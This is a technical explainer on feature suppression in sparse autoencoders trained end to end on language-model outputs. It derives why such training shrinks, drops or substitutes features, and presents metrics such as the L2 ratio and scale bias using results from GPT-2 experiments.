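# Feature suppression in sparse autoencoders trained end to end, and what it does to interpretability

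## What a sparse autoencoder is and what end-to-end training changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret its internal state. It converts that state, a dense vector of numbers with no evident meaning, into a much longer vector that is almost all zeros. Researchers hope that each of the few nonzero entries stands for something a person can name, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. Most SAEs are trained to rebuild the internal state accurately from those few entries. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead proposed training SAEs end to end, so that the larger network's final output stays the same when the rebuilt state replaces the original. An SAE can meet that criterion and still weaken or lose things that the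 network represents, which is called feature suppression.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model such as GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from this vector and adds the result back into it. The numbers in the vector at a given point in the model are the activations there. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

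Each layer first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries and rescales the centred vector to a fixed length, usually with a learned adjustment afterwards. If two centred vectors point the same way, the layer receives the same input from both, even if one is ten times as long as the other. This gives an end-to-end SAE room to shrink its output. Length still matters because the layer adds its result to the unnormalised vector, so the same result has a larger relative effect when that vector is short.

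Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in this space. If "this text is French" is a feature, then some direction among the 768 dimensions represents it, and the activation extends further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. The space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed with small artificial networks that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. Because the directions overlap, measuring the activation along one also picks up some of the others, which is called interference.

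Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An SAE likewise has a nonlinearity and far more units than the activation has dimensions.

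### Encoder, decoder and bias

Write a for the activation vector at the layer of interest. An SAE computes

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

where z is the sparse code and â ("a-hat") is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is one latent. The encoder E has a row of weights for every latent. Multiplying that row with the activation and adding the latent's own bias, an entry of b, gives a number called the pre-activation. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and passes positive ones through, so a latent is active only when its pre-activation is above zero. The decoder D has a column for every latent, and this column is the direction that the latent writes. The reconstruction is therefore a fixed vector c, the decoder bias, plus a sum of a few directions, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired.

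Features belong to the model and exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. An SAE's latents are estimates of those features. A latent can be wrong in direction or size, and some features may have no latent. Shi and colleagues keep the two terms separate because an SAE is supposed to establish the match between them.

### Sparsity

Without a limit on the number of active latents, an SAE could copy its input by using thousands of them, and nobody could interpret the result. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token. L0 is a bad training target because a small change in the weights almost never changes the count, so the gradient is almost always zero. Designers have found several ways to avoid this problem.

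The oldest way to make the latents sparse is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of their sizes to the training loss. It has a slope everywhere and pushes weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks strong latents that ought to be on. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty for this reason. The penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser, because halving a latent's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder column halves its penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, most designs force every decoder column to have length one.

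Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. L0 is then k, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) still decided separately whether each latent is active, but gave each one a learned threshold. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 5 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through, and lowering the bias by 0.3 to remove it also reduces the 5 to 4.7. Their JumpReLU function outputs zero below the threshold and the unchanged pre-activation above it, so with a threshold of 1 the latent gives 0 and 5. They train it with a penalty on L0 itself, and estimate the missing slope from how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold.

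All of this is independent of what the SAE is trained to match. Braun and colleagues combined end-to-end training with an L1 penalty. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained end-to-end SAEs with TopK, at the same sparsity as their reconstruction-trained ones. An L1 penalty produces some shrinkage under any objective, so shrunken latents in an end-to-end SAE trained with L1 can't be attributed entirely to end-to-end training.

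### The training losses

Here y is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and ŷ is that distribution when â replaces a and the remaining layers run as usual. The three kinds of SAE have the following losses, each with an L1 penalty.

Reconstruction-trained: ‖a − â‖² + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(N − l) · Σ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

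The first term of the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The term ‖z‖₁ is the L1 penalty, and φ sets its weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. In the last loss, l is the SAE's layer and N is the number of layers. The sum compares the altered model's activations, âₖ, with the original model's, aₖ, at each later layer from k = l + 1 to N − 1, and β sets the weight of this comparison. The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Gradients pass back through its later layers but change only the SAE.

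Neither end-to-end loss contains the term ‖a − â‖², so nothing at the SAE's own layer directly pushes the reconstruction to match the length or content of the activation it replaces. Any pressure to match comes indirectly, through the output or the later layers. Braun and colleagues added the downstream terms because, without them, the altered model might reach the same output by a different route, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else.

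The motivation for dropping the reconstruction loss was that squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that variation. An SAE with a limited number of latents may therefore use many of them for directions that hardly affect the output.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) proposes a compromise called KL fine-tuning. The autoencoder trains on reconstruction as usual, then on both squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. The KL divergence is rescaled at every step so that the two losses count equally.

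Reconstruction is still the usual training objective, and the large public collections use it, partly because each step of end-to-end training requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the language model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, trained with squared error and an L0 penalty. An SAE downloaded today was most likely trained on reconstruction, while people who use end-to-end SAEs mostly train their own or take them from research code.

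### Cross-entropy increase and the main experiment

Whatever objective an SAE was trained on, researchers usually judge it by inserting its reconstruction into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They measure this with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Cross-entropy increase is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction inserted minus the cross-entropy of the unmodified model. Gao and colleagues call it delta cross-entropy, and He and colleagues call it delta LM loss.

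Raw increases in cross-entropy are hard to interpret, and a small one can hide substantial damage. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older scale that compares the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts the real text, so an SAE that worsens predictions on some tokens and happens to improve them on others can show an increase near zero. The KL divergence in the end-to-end loss compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, so both kinds of change increase it.

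Braun and colleagues supply most of the direct evidence on suppression in end-to-end SAEs. They worked mainly on GPT-2 small, inserting SAEs into the residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero). Each SAE began with 46,080 latents, 60 per residual stream dimension, and trained on 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens of web text, about 410 million tokens. All three kinds of SAE used ReLU encoders, unit-length decoder columns and an L1 penalty. The design choices were those that worked best for the reconstruction-trained SAE, so any bias in the set-up probably favoured that kind. In the downstream variant, β was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, so activations after layer 10 were constrained much less.

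They trained each kind at a range of penalty weights, and for close study picked SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount. GPT-2 small on its own has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on their evaluation text. The increases for the nine chosen SAEs were:

| SAE inserted before | Reconstruction-trained | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
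| Layer 6 | 0.144 | 0.145 | 0.124 |
| Layer 10 | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

The match is rough and holds only for this one quantity. The end-to-end SAEs in the table reach their scores with at most about half as many active latents per token as the reconstruction-trained ones, so a difference between two SAEs in the same row can come from the objective, the number of active latents, or both. After training, between 15,000 and 41,000 of the original 46,080 latents in these SAEs were still alive. Braun and colleagues count a latent as alive if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

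### Shrinkage, omission and substitution

In the older literature, feature suppression means only that latents fire too weakly. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) explains it with a model that has a single feature in one dimension, whose value is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Ideally, the latent would also be 1 when the feature is present. If training minimises squared error plus c times the latent's value, the latent instead settles at s = 1 − c/2, which minimises (1 − s)² + c·s. With c = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9, so the SAE still detects the feature every time and gets only its magnitude wrong. This is called shrinkage, a term that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) also uses for the systematic underestimation of feature activations.

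By the same arithmetic, a feature can disappear altogether. When the squared error is averaged over d dimensions, a feature of strength g is reconstructed with strength g − cd/2, so any feature weaker than cd/2 is reduced to zero. This is omission, where the activation contains a feature but no latent is active for it.

End-to-end training can also leave out parts of the activations because they have little effect on the output. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a group of 593 latents in the reconstruction-trained SAE that all pointed partly away from one high-variance direction. The end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction had only two latents in that region, and it reproduced the direction badly except at the first token of a sequence. Changing the activation along that direction at later tokens hardly altered the model's predictions. This counts as a missing feature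 only if the direction was a feature in the first place. The activations vary most along it, but that alone does not mean the model uses it to represent something, and the 593 latents had no obvious common theme.

Substitution is harder to notice because the latents are active and the output is right, but the latents represent the wrong content. For example, a model might represent "this text is French", which makes "le" a likely next word. An SAE could drop the French feature and fire a latent that pushes directly towards "le". The prediction for that token would be the same, but someone reading the latents would conclude that the model had represented a word rather than a language. Braun and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens by training each kind of SAE twice, from different random seeds. The two SAEs trained on reconstruction learned similar directions, as did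 the two trained end to end with downstream reconstruction. The two trained end to end without it learned quite different directions but produced much the same output. Two such different sets are unlikely to both be the model's own directions, unless each run found a different part of a larger set.

More recent work sometimes uses "suppress" to mean dropping features as well as shrinking them. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's, and train the last layer on the divergence from the model's output. They halve the number of active latents from 64 to 32 between the two phases of training. They write that the design may suppress features that contribute less to the second phase's objective, but that tightening the sparsity does not by itself establish that every discarded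 feature was irrelevant to the output.

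## Why training on the model's output shrinks or drops features

### Shrinkage under a reconstruction loss

Wright and Sharkey's one-feature model of shrinkage is the starting point for the end-to-end case. Let a be a plain number here, the strength of the feature, and let f be the value of its latent. If the latent's decoder column points exactly along the feature, the loss is

(a − f)² + φf

Raising f slightly reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(a − f) and adds to the penalty at a rate of φ. The two rates are equal when the latent falls φ/2 short of the feature, so the best value is

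f = max(a − φ/2, 0)

Every feature therefore loses the same amount, φ/2. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) attribute this to using the encoder both to detect whether a feature is present and to estimate its strength, although the penalty helps only with detection.

Wright and Sharkey named this effect "feature suppression" after finding it in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents at each layer. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations.

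To repair this, they gave each latent a scaling factor and froze the encoder so that every latent would keep firing on the same tokens. They then trained the scaling factors and the decoder on up to 100 million tokens without the sparsity penalty. Averaged over the layers, squared error fell by 9%, and the perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) that the SAE had added to the model's predictions fell by 24%. Training only the scaling factors reduced squared error by 6% and the added perplexity by 16%. When they trained the encoder as well, the latents lost much of their sparsity.

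The formula fit their data only moderately well. It implies that fine-tuning should add about the same amount to every latent's value, regardless of the feature's strength or frequency. In the layer they studied most closely, the amount added was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08, using the logarithm of strength) but clearly correlated with frequency (0.57). After they controlled for frequency, the correlation with strength rose to 0.38. The one-feature model leaves out the interference between real features.

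Correcting the activation sizes also repairs only part of the damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1-trained SAE on a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but the SAE still performed much worse than one they had trained from the start to detect which latents are active separately from estimating how active they are. The L1 penalty had evidently led the first SAE to learn worse directions too.

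### The threshold when the loss is output divergence

In an end-to-end loss, KL divergence takes the place of squared error. The same calculation then needs to know how much KL a given error produces. Let ε be the error vector, the reconstruction minus the original activation. KL is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so it has no slope at that point, and for small errors the leading term is quadratic:

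KL ≈ ½ εᵀGε

*Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) derives this expansion for probability distributions in general, where G is the Fisher information matrix. KL is not symmetric, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that swapping its two arguments gives the same quadratic term. The order therefore doesn't matter when errors are small.

For a language model, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) write the matrix as G = JᵀΣJ in *The Geometric Wall*. J describes how much each token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, changes when the activation changes slightly. Σ = diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of next-token probabilities, converts changes in logits into changes in those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and moving one unit along some direction raises only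 the first token's logit, by 1. The sensitivity of that direction is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The same step therefore matters about 25 times less when the model is already confident in its prediction. An activation also affects predictions at later tokens through attention. The end-to-end loss includes those predictions, so the G that matters in training sums the effects on the current and later predictions.

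Now go back to one latent with a unit-length decoder column d. If the latent has value f where the feature has strength a, the error has length a − f along d. Write g = dᵀGd for the output sensitivity of that direction. The loss is

½g(a − f)² + φf

and its minimum is at

f = max(a − φ/g, 0)

The shortfall now varies between features. With φ = 0.1 and a feature of strength 5, the latent's best value is 4.9 if g = 1, only slightly below 5, and 3 if g = 0.05. If g = 0.01, the shortfall would be 10, twice the strength of the feature, so the latent stays at zero. The three features are equally strong in the activation and differ only in g, the output's sensitivity to them. With g = 2, the formula is the same as the one for reconstruction, so in this sense a reconstruction loss treats every direction as if its output sensitivity were 2.

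This derivation treats one feature at a time and assumes small errors, but a missing feature of strength 5 may not be a small error. It is better for identifying which features are at risk of being shrunk or dropped than for predicting a latent's exact value.

Sensitivity varies from token to token, but the encoder is a fixed function of the activation. A feature of strength 5 might have sensitivity 1 on one in a hundred of the tokens where it is present and 0 on the rest. If the encoder cannot tell these tokens apart, the best value depends on the average sensitivity, 0.01, and is again zero at φ = 0.1. The SAE then lacks the feature even on the tokens where the model uses it. This could affect any feature that is constantly present but rarely affects the output.

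Training can also drop features that cancel each other. Suppose two features always occur together, each with strength 5 and sensitivity 1, and push the output in nearly opposite directions. Removing one changes the output a lot, but removing both changes it very little. If the cross term d₁ᵀGd₂ between their directions d₁ and d₂ is −0.98, the shortfall for each becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5, so both latents go to zero. If only one of the features were present, its latent would be 4.9. When a model computes something early and overrides it later, the latents may therefore show no sign of the early computation.

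For larger errors, the order of the arguments does matter. Suppose the original model gives some token a probability of 5% and the altered model gives it one in a million, with the other probabilities scaled up to fill the gap. KL(ŷ, y), which averages over the altered distribution ŷ, is then about 0.05, while the reverse order gives about 0.49. The first order therefore penalizes an SAE much less for omitting features that only keep a minor alternative's probability from falling to near zero. The KL function in PyTorch, the library most researchers use, takes its arguments in the opposite order to the usual notation, so it is worth checking which version the code computes when training such an SAE.

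### Normalisation and length

Braun and colleagues attribute the shrinkage in their end-to-end SAEs to layer normalisation. The clearest case is an SAE placed after the model's last layer, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to probabilities follow. If the encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder bias are all halved, ReLU preserves the scaling, so the same latents fire at half their former values. The reconstruction keeps its direction but is half as long. The normalisation removes the difference in length, so the KL divergence is unchanged while the L1 penalty halves. Each further halving of these parameters has the same effect.

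The loss therefore has no minimum here and keeps falling as the length shrinks towards zero. The SAE's final state depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the tiny constant that layer normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero. In the formula, g = 0 for the activation's own direction, so φ/g is unbounded.

Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to all 768 entries of GPT-2's residual stream doesn't change the input to any later layer. Getting the component in this direction wrong reduces the accuracy of a reconstruction-trained SAE but not of an end-to-end SAE. An explanation of what the model computes can leave this component out.

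When the autoencoder is earlier in the network, the remaining layers oppose the shrinkage, because the vectors they write keep their size while the stream they write to is shorter. A two-dimensional example illustrates this, using plain length normalisation without subtracting the mean. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a layer writes (0, 1). Their sum is (3, 5), which points 59 degrees from the horizontal axis. If the stream is scaled by 0.15, it becomes (0.45, 0.6). Its direction is unchanged, so the layer still writes (0, 1), but the sum is now (0.45, 1.6), at 74 degrees. Normalisation cannot undo this turn of about 15 degrees, so the next layer reads a different input and may write something different.

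The vector sx + w points the same way as x + w/s for any positive s. Shrinking the stream x to 0.15 of its length therefore gives the sum the same direction as making the write w almost seven times larger.

A small amount of shrinkage raises KL very little. If the stream in the example is only 10% too short, the turn is about half a degree. The turn grows in proportion to the shrinkage, and KL grows roughly with the square of the turn. The L1 penalty falls in proportion to the shrinkage, so near full length, shrinking always lowers the penalty by more than it raises KL. An end-to-end SAE with an L1 penalty should therefore shrink its reconstructions somewhat at every depth, by an amount that depends on the layers that follow.

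Shrinkage should therefore be mild in early layers and severe in late ones, because resistance to it weakens as the later layers add less relative to the length of the stream. An SAE inserted before layer 2 of GPT-2 small has ten layers after it, one before layer 6 has six, and one before layer 10 has two. Later layers also tend to write larger vectors. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the stream in several language models. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it almost five times as long by the end. The layers in between must therefore add at least 3.9 times the stream's length at layer 5, while the last two of them need to add only 9% of its length when it reaches them. Heimersheim and Turner found that the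 stream in GPT-2 small grows even faster than exponentially.

The growth of the stream also promotes shrinkage in a second way. A longer activation needs larger latent values, so shrinking it by a given fraction reduces the penalty more. As both arguments predict, the reconstruction lengths that Braun and colleagues measured fall from layer 2 to layer 6 to layer 10. Differences in the penalty weight explain part of this at most. The end-to-end SAEs they compared had a sparsity coefficient of 0.5 at layer 2, 3 at layer 6 and 1.5 at layer 10. The heavier penalty may well account for some of the fall between layers 2 and 6, but between layers 6 and 10 the coefficient halved and the reconstructions still became shorter.

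Adding downstream reconstruction terms makes the loss penalise missing length. These terms compare later activations before normalisation, and the residual stream carries any shortfall in length forward to those activations. The penalty is weak at layer 10, where the terms' weight, β, was small.

### TopK and L0 penalties

For reconstruction-trained SAEs, replacing the L1 penalty with TopK removes shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing which latents were active on each token and adjusting only their values to lower the reconstruction error. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but showed no upward bias in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy model that stores 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions. The values rose by 22.5% under L1 and changed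 by −0.05% under TopK.

In TopK SAEs, the squared error keeps the latent values correct, since the TopK step does not constrain their size. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an end-to-end version trained only on the KL divergence. For an SAE after the last layer, multiplying the encoder and the decoder bias by any positive number leaves the ranking of the latents unchanged, so the same k stay active. The reconstruction changes length but not direction, and the loss stays the same. The length therefore depends on how the SAE was initialised and on the course of training. For SAEs earlier in the network, the loss does favour the correct length because later layers add their own outputs to the reconstruction, but the effect is weak when few layers remain.

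L1 pushes reconstructions to be short, but nothing therefore does so in such an SAE, and another training run may give a long reconstruction where this one gave a short one. Without first rescaling the reconstructions, it would be a mistake to compare latent values between two such SAEs or to read a small value as a sign that a feature is faint.

TopK can still omit features because it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token needs more or fewer, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. To second order, omitting a feature of strength a and sensitivity g increases KL by ½ga². Suppose one slot is left and two features remain, one with strength 5 and sensitivity 0.01, the other with strength 1 and sensitivity 1. Omitting the first increases KL by 0.125 and omitting the second increases it by 0.5, so the second should get the slot. But TopK ranks latents by value, so it keeps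 the first if decoder columns have unit length and both latents match their features' strengths.

Training can correct this by lowering the first latent's encoder weights until its value falls below 1, so that the better feature is selected instead. But on tokens with less competition, where the first latent is still selected, it now fires at less than a fifth of the right strength. Competition between latents can therefore bring back shrinkage even without a penalty on size. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) avoids the conflict by letting sensitivity influence which latents are selected.

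In Bal's toy experiments, which used reconstruction losses, SAEs sometimes learned a feature's direction but failed to detect the feature. Bal looked for features whose direction closely matched a decoder column, then checked whether that column's latent was ever active when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, the latent never fired for 17 of 22 matched features, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. He attributes some of the failures in the bad SAE to latents that lose the TopK selection. The failures in the good SAE come from pairs of features that the toy model stores in exactly opposite directions. End-to-end training adds other reasons for an SAE to drop features.

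JumpReLU SAEs usually have a penalty on the number of active latents. If each active latent adds a fixed amount φ to the loss, keeping a feature lowers the loss when ½ga² exceeds φ, or when a exceeds √(2φ/g). At φ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.45 for g = 1, 2 for g = 0.05 and 4.5 for g = 0.01. Such an SAE would not shrink the features it keeps, but it would still drop features with little effect on the output, and at the last layer it would constrain the length no more than TopK does.

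### Why different latents can produce the same output

Substitution has a related cause. Many different activations lead to the same prediction, and an end-to-end loss is the same for all of them. Zaher and colleagues describe the local version, in which a reconstruction can move a small distance along some directions without changing the logits, and so without changing the loss. Larger changes can also cancel out in the later layers, which are nonlinear. Karvonen says training on KL alone worsens the reconstruction of the activations because several plausible paths through the model lead to the same output.

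An L1 penalty then favours whichever of these activations the SAE can write with the smallest sum of coefficients, which need not be the one the model had. Suppose the model represents "this text is French" along a direction with sensitivity 1, and the activation extends 5 units along it. Another direction, at right angles to the first, changes the output in the same way but three times as strongly per unit. Sensitivity scales with the square of the effect, so this second direction has g = 9. The SAE can match the output with 5 units of the French direction or 1.67 units of the other. With φ = 0.1, the lowest total loss is 0.495 using the French direction and 0.166 using the other. The SAE can therefore cut its loss by two thirds by replacing the feature that was active in the model with one that was not.

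A reconstruction loss would penalize this exchange, because leaving out 5 units in one direction and adding 1.67 in another gives a squared error of almost 28. Under TopK with a KL loss, the exchange doesn't change the loss, so the two solutions are tied. The SAE may then learn either one, depending on its random initial weights. Such ties, and near-ties under L1, would explain why the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained end to end from different seeds learned different directions.

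The SAE can replace a feature only if the substitute works everywhere the SAE uses it. If attention at later tokens uses the French feature, for example to choose the right gender for an article three words later, the substitute must provide that information too. A feature that many later components use is therefore hard to imitate. Features near the end of the network should be much easier to imitate, because they do little except raise the logits of certain tokens. Adding reconstruction terms at later layers makes imitation harder.

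Olmo and colleagues write that end-to-end latents appear to be less influential than the latents of ordinary SAEs. This may weaken the argument, since training that favours directions with large effects should produce unusually influential latents. They also cite a hypothesis by Lee and Heimersheim (2024) that end-to-end SAEs achieve their objective by exploiting regions of activation space that the model's activations do not normally reach. The argument could still hold, because a latent may have a strong effect inside the shrunken and altered stream where the SAE uses it, but a weak one when a researcher adds it to a normal activation. If so, the sensitivity G measured at the model's own activations does not reliably indicate what the SAE learned, and the formulas above describe only the beginning of the process, while the reconstruction is still close to the original.

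### What a reconstruction loss leaves out instead

Dropping the end-to-end objective does not solve the problem of omission. Large language models may represent far more features than any existing SAE has latents, in which case every SAE has to leave some of them out, and the objective decides which. A reconstruction loss charges a² for leaving out a feature of strength a, while an end-to-end loss charges about ½ga². The two can rank the same features in opposite order:

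| Feature | Strength a | Output sensitivity g | Cost of omission, squared error | Cost of omission, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, little effect on the output | 5 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.125 |
| Weak, large effect on the output | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

If an SAE has room for only one of two features, training on reconstruction keeps the one with larger activations, while training end to end keeps the one with the stronger effect on the model's output. Olmo and colleagues argue on this basis that reconstruction losses lead SAEs to neglect features that have small activations and strong effects.

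Their evidence comes mostly from GPT-2. They added random perturbations of various lengths to the outputs of the feed-forward part of each layer and measured how the model's cross-entropy changed. Length was a poor predictor of the change, since perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to a factor of a thousand depending on their direction. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss was a better predictor, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. They also compared random directions with the differences between pairs of real activations, which should be combinations of features if features are directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed more steeply along these differences than along random directions.

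That supports the idea that sensitivity carries information about features that squared error ignores. Olmo and colleagues did not measure g itself, because they looked at changes in cross-entropy, not in KL. Zaher and colleagues also argue that squared error and the geometry of the model's predictions need not agree, but their experiments use only ordinary distances between activations.

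## Measuring how far activations have shrunk

An end-to-end SAE with an L1 penalty should return activations that are too short, especially near the end of the network. The first check for a particular SAE is to compare the lengths of its reconstructions with those of the original activations. A reconstruction that leaves something out is also shorter than the original, even when every active latent has the right value, so the later steps separate this effect from suppression.

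### The L2 ratio

Run the language model on ordinary text, pass each token's activation through the SAE, and divide the length of the reconstruction by the length of the original. The L2 ratio is the average over tokens:

L2 ratio = mean of ‖â‖ / ‖a‖

Braun and colleagues computed this measure for the nine SAEs they had matched on cross-entropy increase. They treated position 0, the first token of each sequence, separately because GPT-2 small's activations there are very large, with lengths of around 3,000 just before layer 6.

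| SAE | Position 0: layer 2 | Position 0: layer 6 | Position 0: layer 10 | Later positions: layer 2 | Later positions: layer 6 | Later positions: layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| End-to-end | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

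At token positions after 0, the reconstruction-trained SAEs shorten activations by at most 9%. The end-to-end SAEs shorten them by a third at layer 2 and by 85% at layer 10, and the downstream terms recover only part of the lost length. This steep increase with depth agrees with the prediction that shrinkage grows as fewer layers remain to limit it.

For the downstream variant, the drop from 0.56 to 0.32 may be due as much to the far smaller weight on the downstream terms at layer 10 as to depth.

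Within a layer, the difference in sparsity explains some of the gap. At layer 6, the reconstruction-trained SAE has 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end SAE has 28. Getting the reconstruction-trained SAE down to 28 would take a heavier L1 penalty, which would shrink its activations more. The published ratios cover only SAEs matched on cross-entropy, not on L0.

At position 0 the end-to-end SAEs shrink the activations even more than elsewhere. This fits the explanation from later layers. At layer 6, the SAE cuts an activation of length 3,000 to 0.11 of its length, which is still 330. If that is long compared with what the remaining layers write, they can barely change the activation's direction, and shrinking it has almost no effect on the output.

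With downstream reconstruction, the SAEs at layers 6 and 10 restore the activation length at position 0 almost completely. The downstream loss grows with the square of the missing length, while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the longest activations lose the smallest fraction of their length. The value of 0.14 at layer 2 is odd, since the downstream weight there was the same as at layer 6. This could be because the layers after the SAE write most of the length at position 0, but Braun and colleagues did not test this.

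An average can also hide a wide spread. If the average ratio is 0.5, every token may have lost half its length, or half the tokens may be nearly intact and the other half nearly gone. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends logging the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of all such metrics along with the mean.

### Separating lost length from lost content

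The L2 ratio can fall below 1 because an SAE has omitted a feature, even if it has shrunk nothing. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with strengths 12 and 5, so that its length is 13. If an SAE has a latent for only the stronger feature and gives it exactly the right value, the reconstruction has length 12 and the L2 ratio is 12/13, or 0.92. The reconstruction-trained SAE at layer 6 has the same ratio.

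The missing piece of information is the cosine of the angle between the original and the reconstruction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In this example the cosine is also 12/13. Dividing the L2 ratio by the cosine gives the scale bias, which is 1 here: the reconstruction already has the best length for its direction. In general, the multiplier that brings â as close as possible to a is (â·a)/‖â‖², and the scale bias is its inverse:

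scale bias = ‖â‖² / (â·a) = L2 ratio / cosine

The squared error splits in the same way. If r is the L2 ratio for one token and c is the cosine, then

‖a − â‖² / ‖a‖² = (1 − c²) + (r − c)²

The term 1 − c² is the error in direction, which no rescaling can remove. The term (r − c)² is the error in length, which disappears when the ratio r equals the cosine c.

For the end-to-end SAE at layer 6, the ratio of reconstruction length to activation length is 0.31. Braun and colleagues plotted the distribution of cosines without giving an average, so 0.8 is an illustrative value here. With that cosine, the scale bias is about 0.39, and the squared error is 60% of the activation's squared length. Of those 60 percentage points, 36 come from error in direction and 24 from error in length. Multiplying the reconstruction by 2.6 would remove the length error but not the direction error.

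Because the cosine is never above 1, the scale bias of a reconstruction is never below its L2 ratio. At layer 10, where the end-to-end ratio is 0.15, a cosine between 0.5 and 1 gives a scale bias between 0.15 and 0.30. For missing content to explain all of the lost length, the cosine would have to be 0.15, which is close to a right angle. A reconstruction that far off would probably raise cross-entropy by more than the observed 0.131, so most of the lost length at layer 10 is very probably shrinkage. Computing the scale bias for each token and then averaging is best, because dividing the average ratio by the average cosine gives only an approximation.

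Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a pooled version, the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E‖â‖² / E[â·a]

Here E is the average over tokens, and 1/γ is the single multiplier that minimises the squared error over the whole dataset. For a single token, γ is the scale bias. Since 2 â·a = ‖â‖² + ‖a‖² − ‖a − â‖², γ can be computed from the average squared length of the reconstructions, the average squared length of the activations, and the average squared error. A training run can track γ with almost no extra computation.

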